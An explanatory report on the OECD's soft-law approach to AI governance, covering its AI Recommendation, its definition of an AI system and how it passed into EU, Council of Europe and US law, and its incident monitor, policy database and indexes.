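# How the OECD tries to influence AI policy: non-binding recommendations, shared definitions and evidence

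## Why the OECD recommends instead of making binding rules

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, most of them high-income democracies. In 1961 it replaced the body that had coordinated Marshall Plan relief in Europe. Its permanent staff in Paris, the Secretariat, collect data, draft texts and publish analysis on tax, trade, education and most other fields of economic policy. The OECD began working on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2016. In May 2019 ministers adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first standard on AI agreed between governments. This AI Recommendation, which contains the OECD AI Principles, has no legal force.

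OECD recommendations are soft law, meaning agreed norms that are not legally binding but are expected to influence conduct. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) contrast soft law with hard law, which consists of statutes and treaties, and judge from preliminary evidence that global rules on AI lean towards soft law.

An organisation that works this way needs a theory of change, an account of the steps by which an activity is supposed to lead to the result it aims at. For the OECD's work on AI, the steps come down to four claims:

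1. States will agree to a non-binding text sooner than to a binding one.
2. Legislators will carry the terms of a shared text into national law.
3. Governments that can compare their policies with those of others will learn from them and adjust.
4. Companies that report publicly on how they manage AI risks will manage them better.

This chain is a reconstruction from OECD documents. The closest to an official version is a paper that the OECD (2024) sent to a United Nations advisory body on AI. In it, the OECD describes its primary function as providing a forum for expert analysis and sharing best practice, and argues that AI laws need definitions that work across borders and that common principles help national rules to align. This supports the second and third claims fairly well. The first is implicit in the OECD's choice of non-binding recommendations, and the fourth is drawn from the company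 reporting framework it launched in 2025. The aim throughout is interoperability, the degree to which the same terms, documents and procedures satisfy different countries' rules. The OECD still stressed this aim in its April 2026 input to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

### From expert group to Council

Most OECD texts start in a specialised committee of officials from national ministries. Ault, who had advised the organisation on tax since 1997, describes the process in *Reflections on the Role of the OECD in Developing International Tax Norms* (2009). Secretariat staff usually write the first draft. Delegates go through it line by line, the chair sums up, and the staff redraft until the delegates approve. The committee then submits the text to the Council, where every member has a seat.

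For AI, the committee on digital policy added a stage at the start of the process. In May 2018 it agreed to form an expert group, which grew to more than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's output into a draft, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the result at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. The Council adopted the recommendation on 22 May.

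The OECD Council adopts texts by mutual agreement, and each member has one vote. A single vote against blocks a text, but if a member abstains, the text passes and does not apply to that member. Members who disagree therefore usually abstain, according to *The Power of Persuasion*, a legal study of the OECD's tax recommendations. Switzerland and Luxembourg did so in 1998 over a Recommendation on harmful tax competition. Ault thinks they judged that vetoing such a visible project would have damaged their standing in later negotiations.

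The OECD's instruments differ in whom they bind:

| Instrument | Who agrees to it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The Council | None, but adherents make a political commitment to do their best to implement it | AI Recommendation, 2019 |
| Decision | The Council | Binds every member except those that abstain | Code of Liberalisation of Capital Movements, 1961 |
| Treaty | States negotiating within the OECD | Binds the states that become parties | Anti-Bribery Convention, 1997 |

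The OECD rarely adopts Decisions. Its members can agree on treaties, such as the Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires its parties to make it a crime to bribe foreign public officials in international business. The convention followed a non-binding 1994 Recommendation on the same subject. But conditions favoured that treaty, because a criminal code can define bribery and the United States, which had banned its own companies from paying such bribes since 1977, wanted its competitors under the same rule.

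A non-binding recommendation can also shape binding rules. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Model Tax Convention* recommends that members follow a model text whenever they sign tax treaties with one another. Members are bound by the treaties they base on the model, though not by the model itself.

### What governments signed up to in 2019

The AI Recommendation sets out five principles for everyone with a part or a stake in AI:

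- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy included
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Some of these are fairly concrete. Under transparency, organisations should give people harmed by an AI system's output enough information to challenge it. Under accountability, they should be able to trace the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system. Five further recommendations are for governments, which should invest in research, foster access to data and computing, shape rules that work across borders and encourage innovation, prepare workers for change, and co-operate internationally. The current wording includes amendments made in May 2024.

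In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and other large economies outside the OECD, welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD's Recommendation. This spread the ideas beyond the OECD's members, but welcoming the principles does not make a country an adherent, the OECD's term for a state that has committed itself to the Recommendation.

The OECD's AI recommendation had 42 original adherents (AIhub, *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence*, 2019), the 36 OECD members of the time and six others. In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) counted 46 at the end of 2023: all 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, which brings the total to 47, the figure on the OECD's website in July 2026. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation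 on AI* (2025) instead gives ten non-member adherents, which would make 48. Counting the European Union as one of the ten may explain the difference.

Non-members may have to do more than sign to join an OECD Recommendation. When Kazakhstan adhered to a different Recommendation, on public integrity, the OECD first reviewed the country's integrity system and the Secretary-General then confirmed the accession by letter, according to Kabar's *Kazakhstan joins OECD Recommendation on Public Integrity* (2026). Countries seeking full membership are examined more strictly. According to the Thai government's *Thailand Accelerates OECD Membership Bid*, OECD experts are assessing how closely Thai law and policy match the organisation's benchmarks, and Thai officials are adapting legislation to pass. Ignoring a non-binding standard can therefore carry a real penalty for a candidate, though existing members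 face no such test.

The Council also instructed its digital policy committee to monitor implementation and report back within five years, which it did in 2024. The next report is due within five years of the 2024 revision, and later reports are due at least every ten years.

Participation widened again in July 2024, when the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments founded in 2020 whose secretariat the OECD already hosted. According to the OECD, the combined partnership began with 44 countries: the OECD's members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Serbia, Senegal and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia brought the number to 46 in February 2026, and the European Union also takes part. India, Serbia and Senegal had not adhered to the Recommendation by the end of 2023, so the merger let them take part in the work without first committing to it. China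 has not adhered to the Recommendation and is not a member of the partnership.

### Does leaving out legal force make agreement easier?

The 2019 timetable is evidence that governments can agree on non-binding recommendations quickly. Forty-two governments adopted the OECD's AI recommendation twelve months after the decision to convene experts. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, chose a treaty on AI instead, which opened for signature in September 2024. By March 2026, 18 countries and the European Union had signed it but none had ratified it, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026).

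That comparison is a little too favorable to the OECD, because a treaty commits its parties to more and, unlike a Recommendation, has to be ratified. Soft law can also be slow. Ault mentions an OECD report on how to attribute a company's profits to its foreign branches that took more than a decade to draft.

Double taxation is a clearer test of why the OECD uses non-binding texts, because the organisation and the problem stay the same while the choice between binding and non-binding rules varies. A single multilateral treaty would have produced more uniform rules than hundreds of bilateral treaties. *The Power of Persuasion* concludes that governments did not agree enough to make a multilateral treaty practical, and that the non-binding model convention was the next best option.

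Recommendations are also easier to update than treaties. When generative AI made the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system look dated, the committee approved new wording on 16 October 2023 and the Council adopted it on 8 November. Countries would normally have had to ratify an amendment to a treaty.

Supporters of soft law can also point to the OECD's Privacy Guidelines of 1980, a Recommendation that organisations limit the personal data they collect, state their purpose and let people see and correct their records. Similar rules are now law in much of the world, most prominently the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), treats the GDPR as soft law that became binding after decades in which non-binding frameworks influenced its content. The path was less direct than that suggests,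 because the Council of Europe opened a binding data protection treaty in January 1981, only months after the OECD's guidelines, and the GDPR replaced an EU directive of 1995. Floridi adds that the European transition was supported by a dominant regulator, a triggering event and a well-defined subject, which AI mostly lacks.

The OECD's process makes agreement easier, but it can produce vague wording. Ault, who mostly admires the process, repeats a delegate's joke that if one country says the world is flat and another says it is round, the OECD reports that it is "an attractive shape" and declares a consensus. Parts of the AI Recommendation are open to the same criticism. AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks, but the text sets no threshold. Governments "should consider" public investment, and the paragraph on testing AI and co-operating across borders uses "as appropriate"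 twice. A government could do very little and still plausibly claim to comply. Ault does think ambiguity can be useful, because it lets negotiators set a dispute aside and return to it later. The OECD has returned to its AI text, amending it in 2023 and 2024.

One member can also hold up the OECD's work, and the best-documented case again comes from tax. In May 2001 the US Treasury Secretary, Paul O'Neill, withdrew support from the campaign against harmful tax competition. The OECD then dropped one of its criteria for identifying tax havens and promised not to penalise havens sooner than its own members. Ault thinks the damage was small. In 2000 the OECD had identified 47 preferential tax regimes among its members as potentially harmful, and by the time he wrote, governments had abolished or amended some and closer study had cleared the rest. But the tax project had tools that the AI Recommendation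 lacks. Any member could ask for a review of another's tax regime, and the Council had recommended co-ordinated countermeasures.

American policy has since moved in O'Neill's direction. On 20 January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD's global tax deal had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it. Three weeks later his government declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The Kazakh government's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* describes a joint statement, signed in Washington, that favours "pro-innovation regulation" and support for start-ups. The United States nevertheless remains a member of the OECD and an adherent to the AI Recommendation, which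 it backed during Trump's first term. This is consistent with states tolerating soft law more readily than hard law. Because the United States is still a member, the OECD cannot strengthen the text unless it at least abstains.

Tallberg and colleagues describe AI development as concentrated in a handful of companies in the United States, China and Europe. China is not an OECD member, so an agreement among members leaves out one of these three centres. Non-binding agreements can include more countries. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding Recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021 that 193 countries endorsed, by Golpayegani and colleagues' count. The OECD adopted its own recommendation two and a half years earlier, partly because its members were fewer and more like-minded and partly because the text had no legal force.

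### Soft law that hardens and soft law that substitutes

Even if states agree sooner to non-binding text, the agreement may lead nowhere. Floridi calls soft law iterative when it moves step by step towards binding rules, and substitutive when it takes the place of enforcement. He argues that AI governance has produced far too much of the substitutive kind. Officials and companies learn to discount declarations of urgency because nothing enforceable follows them. He compares this to crying wolf, except that the danger is real each time and people ignore the warning because they have learned that nobody will act.

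He also thinks such texts do harm, because they create an illusion of protection and absorb political energy that might have gone into legislation. His examples include Robodebt, an Australian scheme that unlawfully calculated welfare debts, and SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court struck down in 2020. He writes that both arose in countries that had formally adopted AI ethics principles. But the automated phase of Robodebt began in 2016 and the legal basis for SyRI dates from 2014, well before either government adopted the OECD's principles. The cases show that harm occurred without binding safeguards, but they hardly show that soft law had made anyone complacent.

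His test for telling the two kinds apart while a text is still under negotiation is more useful. It has four indicators, and the AI Recommendation does better on some than on others.

The first indicator is a review mechanism or an expiry date. The AI Recommendation meets this indicator because it requires reviews, and the 2024 review led to amendments. Later reviews can be up to ten years apart, which is a long time for AI.

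The OECD's AI Recommendation contains no explicit statement that it prepares the way for a binding instrument, and it sets no timeline for one. It calls on governments to "review and adapt" their own regulatory frameworks as appropriate, but does not commit them to negotiate a treaty or an OECD Decision.

The Council gives specific tasks to its digital policy committee and that committee's working party on AI, but the text identifies the parties whose conduct is supposed to change only as "governments" and "AI actors". The term "AI actors" covers anyone with an active role in an AI system's life cycle.

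The last indicator is monitoring or reporting, "however minimal". The OECD's committee must report to the Council, and the Secretariat invites national contact points to update a survey of AI policies twice a year. These arrangements meet the indicator, although the duty to report falls on the committee, not on governments.

So the AI Recommendation clearly meets two indicators, partly meets one and fails the one most important to the distinction, a path to a binding instrument. Floridi still concludes that, among the prominent international texts, only the OECD AI Principles arguably qualify as iterative. That is hard to reconcile with his remark that the indicators are "necessary, not sufficient", because if each were necessary, the missing path would disqualify the Principles.

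He gives his reasons in a footnote, where he judges most of the rival texts by the indicators but defends the OECD's by what happened afterwards. He says that the organisation put the principles into practice through peer review and that they featured in the legislative history of the EU's AI Act. The claim about peer review is generous, since the monitoring that the OECD described to its Council in 2024 relies largely on what governments report about themselves. He may also be too hard on UNESCO. He says its Recommendation creates no monitoring mechanism, but it has a section on monitoring and evaluation.

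The reference to the AI Act is the stronger argument. Floridi himself says that the principles succeeded because of their institutional setting, which he says includes the EU's power to legislate. On that reading, the AI Recommendation is iterative only where a legislature with its own powers chooses to use it, and whether it belongs to the first kind depends more on how much of it lawmakers have adopted than on how it was drafted.

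## How a shared definition of AI passes into national law

Every law on AI has to define what it applies to. If two legislatures use the same definition, a company that sells software for screening job applicants can work out once, rather than twice, whether the software counts as AI, and then look up its duties under each law. This is the reasoning behind the OECD's second claim, that legislators who use the same terms write laws that are easier to reconcile, even where the rules themselves differ. In a post on its revised definition, the OECD argued, without giving evidence, that if all governments agreed on one definition, this would allow "for interoperability across jurisdictions".

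### The definition, element by element

The OECD defines "AI system" rather than "AI" because a system is a more tangible subject for policy. The definition first appeared in the 2019 AI Recommendation, and the Council revised it in November 2023. The definition in Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, a binding 2024 regulation, has nearly the same elements.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
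|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | machine-based | machine-based | machine-based |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | as OECD, 2023 |
| Operation | makes outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | as OECD, 2023 |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus content | as OECD, 2023 |
| Effect | influences "real or virtual environments" | can influence "physical or virtual environments" | as OECD, 2023 |
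| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | as OECD, 2019 |
| Adaptiveness | absent | systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

"Machine-based" rules out very little beyond people working by hand, and the change to the objectives matters more. The OECD dropped "human-defined" because developers do not write down every objective that a system pursues. It explained the new wording in a memorandum in March 2024 (OECD, 2024), and the OECD's *What is AI?* summarises the main points. A developer can encode an objective directly, such as a function to maximise. An objective can also be implicit in rules, as when a driving system has the rule "if the traffic light is red, stop" but no explicit goal of avoiding accidents, or in training data, as when a language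 model learns to imitate human text. Some systems learn what their users want only by interacting with them.

"Infers" is the most important addition. According to the OECD's 2023 post, a system infers how to generate an output when it processes input through one or more models and their algorithms. An image recogniser, for instance, runs a picture's pixels through a neural network to produce a label. In the memorandum, the phrase also covers building the system, when a developer or a learning algorithm derives the model from data.

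The other changes are smaller. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, although it regards content as technically a subset of the other outputs. It replaced "real" with "physical" because the old contrast implied that virtual environments were not real. The OECD describes systems as varying in autonomy and adaptiveness, but does not require a minimum of either. Autonomy is the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement. Adaptiveness means that a system keeps changing after its release, as a speech recogniser does when it adjusts to its owner's voice. This matters to regulators because the results of a safety test done at release may no longer apply.

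### A thermostat, a regression and a language model

A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C is a machine with an explicit objective. It takes input from a sensor, and its output changes the temperature of a room, so whether it is an AI system depends on whether it infers anything. The OECD's explanations don't settle this. They cover systems built from hand-written rules and call the definition inclusive, with systems ranging "from simple to complex". But the rule-based systems they describe reason over explicit representations of some part of the world, such as factories, goods and workers, while a thermostat only compares two numbers.

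European legislators closed this gap in Recital 12 of the AI Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law. It excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

A fitted linear regression is a better test. Suppose an estate agent's software predicts the price of a house as *a* + *b* × floor area. The computer chooses the *a* and *b* that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual prices in past sales. The software has an explicit objective, derives a model from data and produces a prediction that can influence the seller's asking price. It fairly clearly qualifies as an AI system under the memorandum's reading of "infer". A regression line printed in a journal article probably does not, because it is hard to call it a system. The OECD accepts that a regulator may need further criteria to narrow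 the definition for a particular use.

Large language models fit the definition most easily. The OECD uses ChatGPT as its own example of a system with implicit objectives, and the word "content" covers what such a system produces. The system doesn't have to keep learning after release, because adaptiveness is optional. It is less clear where the system begins. The OECD calls a model a core component of an AI system, which suggests that a chatbot is a system but the model behind it is not. The EU dealt with this by regulating general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter of the AI Act.

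### Who took the wording from whom

The clearest case of borrowing is the Council of Europe's AI treaty, a framework convention. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) says the definition "is drawn from" the OECD's revised text. The drafters cited the quality of the OECD's work and the need to harmonise terms so that countries could apply several instruments coherently in their own law. The two definitions differ only in details, such as the treaty's use of "may influence" instead of the OECD's "can influence" to describe how outputs affect environments.

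So far the treaty has put the definition into little binding law. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the European Union had ratified it on 15 May 2026. In mid-June the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 20 countries that had signed, but only the EU had ratified, and the page gave no date of entry into force.

The evidence is strong but less direct for the AI Act. Recital 12 calls for a definition "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI", without naming the OECD. The OECD said it revised its definition when it did partly to align with rule-making in the EU and Japan. When the Council adopted the revision, Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the wording was expected to enter the Act, and most of it did.

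The EU may also have influenced the OECD. The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, defined AI as software that is built with techniques listed in an annex and produces outputs such as "content", which the OECD added to its own definition more than two years later. In the Act, European legislators combined the OECD's old and new texts. They kept the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had dropped because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changed over time.

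In the United States, the evidence of the OECD's influence is mostly similar wording. The federal National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, defines AI in almost exactly the OECD's words of 2019, including the phrase "human-defined objectives". Colorado's AI Act of 2024 follows the OECD's 2023 version, with "explicit or implicit" objectives and a system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, but leaves out autonomy and adaptiveness. Neither law credits the OECD in its definition. The similarities are very unlikely to be a coincidence, but Colorado's legislators could have taken the wording from the EU.

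The federal law also shows a drawback of copying the OECD's text into a statute, which is that the wording stays the same until the legislature amends it. When the OECD changed its definition in 2023, the American law kept the wording that the OECD had just judged out of date.

### The same words with a different scope

Regulators and courts decide what a definition means in practice, so two laws with identical wording can still cover different things. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), issued in final form on 29 July 2025, show how far this can go. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but companies and national regulators have little else to go on. The Commission places four groups of systems outside the definition:

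- basic data processing, such as database queries, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by a fixed formula
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average
- systems that improve mathematical optimisation, including machine-learning models that speed up weather simulations or allocate satellite bandwidth

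The OECD would probably agree about the spreadsheets, but it is harder to see how it could agree about chess. Its post on the memorandum gives Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of AI built on human knowledge, and attributes Deep Blue's good moves to a "prodigious ability to reason about future trajectories in the game". Deep Blue searched through moves and scored positions, much like the program that the Commission excludes. The guidelines are also inconsistent on this, because elsewhere they list searching among the operations by which knowledge-based AI systems reason.

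The disagreement over regression matters more. The Commission mentions linear and logistic regression in its passage on optimisation, but the wording is unclear and could exclude either regression itself or only systems that speed it up. The Commission's stated reason, that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, supports the broader exclusion. It treats many years of established use as one sign that a system does only basic data processing. The OECD does not use age as a test. It notes that much of the public no longer thinks of optical character recognition, the software that reads printed text, as AI, even though it uses "textbook AI methods".

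The AI Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and banks have long used logistic regression for that purpose. If regression is not AI, a bank could avoid the Act's duties for high-risk systems by using this older method, even though a wrongly refused applicant would be harmed just as much. Yet the Commission also counts spam filters and fraud detectors trained on labelled examples as AI, and developers often build these with logistic regression too. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, had already complained about the February draft in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

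The exclusions may also conflict with the treaty. Under the Council of Europe's explanatory report, parties may specify the definition further in their own law, but "without limiting its scope". When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply it to private companies through the AI Act. Excluding thermostats is consistent with the report, which contrasts AI with simple software that follows human-made rules, but the report offers no similar support for excluding a model fitted to data. The EU could answer that the treaty only concerns systems able to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and that other EU laws also help to implement it, but that answer looks weak for a credit score.

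Even so, the shared text has narrowed the argument. The OECD and the Commission disagree about old and simple techniques, and almost all of that disagreement is about what counts as "inferring". Nobody disputes that the definition covers language models, image recognisers and self-driving cars. The Commission cites the OECD's memorandum when it describes a system's life cycle, and agrees with the OECD that "infers how to" includes building the model. If the EU had kept its annex of techniques, companies would have had to compare a European list with definitions elsewhere that worked on a different principle. Now companies can start from one set of elements and check for local exceptions.

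The OECD wrote that its definition does not pre-empt the choices of individual jurisdictions, and that there is no clear line between AI and other software. The definition helps determine which systems a law can apply to, but not what the law requires, so two countries can adopt the same definition and impose entirely different duties. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the EU's AI Act, so most disputes about whether a system counts as AI will have no practical effect in the EU.

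### A second attempt, with incidents

The OECD has since applied the same method to AI failures. Governments can only pool reports of failures if they agree on what to report. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, reviewed more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks and proposed two main definitions for the OECD. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. An AI hazard is an event, or a series of events, in which any of these could plausibly lead to an incident. When a driverless car fails to detect a cyclist, the event is an incident if the car hits her and a hazard if she swerves out of the way unhurt.

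The harm can be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. This is broad enough to include psychological harm, as well as a breach of copyright during training, before anyone has used the system. Stricter categories exist for serious incidents and for disasters that may exceed a society's capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to address and what counts as serious. This makes the terms easier to accept but the resulting figures harder to compare.

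In defining a serious incident, the OECD did much of the borrowing. Perset and Aranda aligned their definition with the one in the draft EU AI Act, which they reprint in an annex, but made it broader. The EU's version covers breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, for example, while theirs adds labour and intellectual property rights and harm to communities.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) then set out a common format for reports. It collected 88 possible items from four existing schemes and kept 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the schemes, and the staff added the other 19 to fill gaps. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection with the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of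 the system and the company behind it are optional. This makes it easy for an outsider to file a report, but a regulator could receive a complete report that doesn't identify the company.

Perset and colleagues argue that countries should align their reporting before they set up national schemes, because aligning it afterwards would be costly. Their paper encourages national authorities to test the format but names none that had adopted it. The OECD planned to use the format in its own incidents monitor. Later that year, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found general support for incident reporting in the research literature, but also proposals with "different or even conflicting design choices and policy goals".

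Timing probably explains part of the difference in uptake. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system a month before EU negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act, early enough for them to use it. Its digital policy committee approved the incident definitions on 14 March 2024, one day after the European Parliament voted for an Act that already contained its own definition of a serious incident.

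## Whether data and comparison change what governments do

Once governments use the same terms, they can compare their policies. The OECD's third claim is that governments will copy what works and improve what lags behind when they see their AI policies measured against those of their peers.

Comparison can influence a government in several ways. In peer learning, officials see what comparable countries have done and voluntarily change their own practice. In a formal peer review, other governments examine a country and publish recommendations. Under the Anti-Bribery Convention, for instance, two countries lead the examination of a third. A ranking contains no recommendations and relies on a government being embarrassed by a low position.

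For AI, the OECD relies mostly on peer learning. Adherents to the AI Recommendation do not have to undergo peer review, although in March 2024 the OECD was preparing studies of AI policy in Germany and Egypt. The OECD also avoids rankings. Its November 2026 post *From dialogue to delivery* presents its newest policy tool as support for peer learning, not as a way to rank countries.

### A database that governments fill in themselves

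The OECD's oldest tool for comparison is its database of national AI policies. Each country can appoint government representatives, called national contact points, to answer a survey. The OECD asks them which bodies coordinate AI policy, which initiatives carry out the five recommendations to governments, and which address ethical problems such as unfairness. They classify each initiative under at least one of 25 policy instruments, such as a national strategy or an AI regulation, give its budget, and say whether anyone has evaluated it. They can also correct their country's earlier answers.

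In February 2023 the database held over 800 initiatives from 69 countries, counting the European Union as one, and by early 2024 it covered 70 jurisdictions. The OECD later replaced it with the Policy Navigator, which started with more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, a 2026 design document, puts the number at 2,297. Part of that growth came from staff finding and adding missing initiatives, so it is a poor measure of how much new policy governments have made.

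Staff and contact points check the entries, but the Secretariat does not assess whether the policies work. An official can therefore learn that other countries train civil servants to use AI, but not whether the training helped. The governments running the programmes often don't know either. An outside count found evaluations for only four of 814 government AI programmes. OECD staff replied that most national initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020 and might be too recent to evaluate. That is a fair point about the newer programmes, but without evaluations other governments still cannot tell which policies are worth copying.

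The OECD's reviews of implementation draw heavily on the same database. The 2021 review also drew on expert meetings held between February 2020 and April 2021. The 2023 review was based on initiatives that governments had reported by May of that year. It described national strategies, oversight bodies and regulatory approaches, and gave examples of policies for each of the ten principles so that policymakers could learn from them. In 2024 the OECD told its Council that adherents were implementing the Recommendation. It noted that only a few countries had national AI strategies in 2017, whereas its observatory now contained more than 50.

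These reviews show fairly well what governments have announced, but they are weaker evidence of what governments have done. Because each review relies on self-reporting, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

National auditors can provide a better check. Between May 2024 and December 2025, auditors in 12 countries, nine of them OECD members, compared their governments' preparations for AI under EUROSAI, the association of European public audit offices. They used more than 92 common questions on nine topics and found that some governments had approved AI strategies, while others relied on broader digital strategies, separate initiatives or drafts. A count of strategies can hide these differences. However, the audit was separate from the OECD's monitoring and did not assess whether the OECD had influenced the countries.

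### An index that is not supposed to be a ranking

In February 2026 the OECD began to put numbers on national AI policy. Its OECD.AI Index has five components, one for each of the recommendations to governments. The technical paper, by the OECD (2026), describes how staff combined 28 indicators:

1. They estimated missing values, a step called imputation.
2. They converted the indicators to a common scale, since spending on research and the existence of a law have no common unit.
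3. They gave the indicators weights and combined them into scores.

Each step involves judgement. If staff give more weight to public computing power, for example, a country that has invested in supercomputers will score better without having changed anything. The OECD tested how sensitive the results were to such choices, according to the National Repository of Academic Texts' *ОЕСР* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the paper. The OECD calculated the Index for 2023 and 2024 and found large differences between countries and between components.

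The OECD stresses that the Index is not intended as a country ranking or an absolute measure of implementation. It covers only OECD members so far, and the OECD advises caution in comparing scores across years because the indicators and data may change. A government therefore can't easily tell whether a better score means its reforms have worked. Some indicators also measure results, such as investment in AI, that depend on much more than policy. A country with large technology companies may do well on investment even if its government has done little.

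The Index also came too late for one of its original purposes, which was to inform the 2024 review of the AI Principles. The OECD published it about two years after that review.

Avoiding a league table may be harder than the OECD suggests, because journalists can turn any set of scores into a ranking. The OECD already scores governments on their own use of AI as part of its Digital Government Index. Its *Adopting and governing AI in government* found that this "AI maturity" had improved in most member countries, based on a survey that asks, among other things, whether governments have a strategy for using AI. When the OECD published its latest index, covering 42 countries, Global Government Forum ran the headline *Korea, Australia and Portugal ranked top for digital government* (2026).

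### How a news story becomes an incident

The incidents monitor applies the OECD's definitions of AI incidents and hazards to the news. It draws on Event Registry, a commercial service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an event becomes an entry as follows:

1. The OECD's software collects events that Event Registry has tagged with AI-related concepts, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars.
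2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events from their summaries.
3. The models then classify the individual articles. If two of three articles about an "incident" describe only a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, reads the three articles from the highest-ranked outlets and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity.
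5. The software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The process analyses about 1,000 AI events a day and classes around ten of them as incidents or hazards. The OECD also gives an average of 30 a day on the same page, without explaining the difference.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles, and it accepts that the monitor probably captures only some of the world's incidents. Those it misses are unlikely to be a random sample. Reporters notice a driverless car crash, but a person wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may never learn that AI was involved. A country with a free and active press may look more dangerous than one where newspapers cannot report on the police. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage of AI risks in English-language outlets from six countries,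 and in American outlets of different political leanings. Any differences in what these outlets choose to cover would carry over into the monitor. A long-running story may also be counted more than once, because the OECD stops adding articles to an event after four days and its software is likely to treat later ones as a separate event.

These biases also affect trends. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall without its cases falling if other themes grow faster. The OECD presented a more useful comparison in a January 2026 talk, *AI incidents analysis and trends*. Reported incidents were rising in number but stable relative to all AI-related news events, so more coverage of AI could explain much of the increase. Judging whether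 AI is becoming safer would instead require dividing incidents by how much people use AI.

The monitor is weak as a way to compare countries but better suited to early warning, which is how OECD staff describe it in a paper on anticipating new technologies. A regulator that sees several similar cases abroad can look for others like them at home, even if the total count is unreliable. The OECD plans to add direct submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions, which should capture some cases that journalists miss.

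### Rating AI against people

The AI Capability Indicators, first published in 2025, compare AI systems with people rather than comparing countries. They are meant to help governments plan education and employment policy by showing what AI can do. The OECD spent five years developing the indicators, which cover nine abilities. Six are mental or social: using language, dealing with other people, solving problems, being creative, learning and remembering, and thinking critically, including about one's own thinking. The other three are seeing, handling objects and robotic intelligence.

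Each ability has a five-level scale. The OECD uses level 1 for capabilities that AI mastered long ago and level 5 for systems that can replicate every aspect of the human ability. Experts assign the levels using benchmarks, formal tests and their own judgement, and explain what a system would need to reach the next level. They put GPT-4o at level 3 for language, according to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*.

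The main problem is that these ratings go out of date quickly. The OECD finalised them in November 2024 and called the indicators a beta version. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* left reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, to the next edition. A ministry that used the 2025 ratings would badly underestimate current AI. A later OECD measure compares AI's capabilities with the requirements of different occupations. The gap is smallest in office and administrative work, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, though the OECD does not treat a small gap as a prediction of job losses.

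### Examples instead of scores

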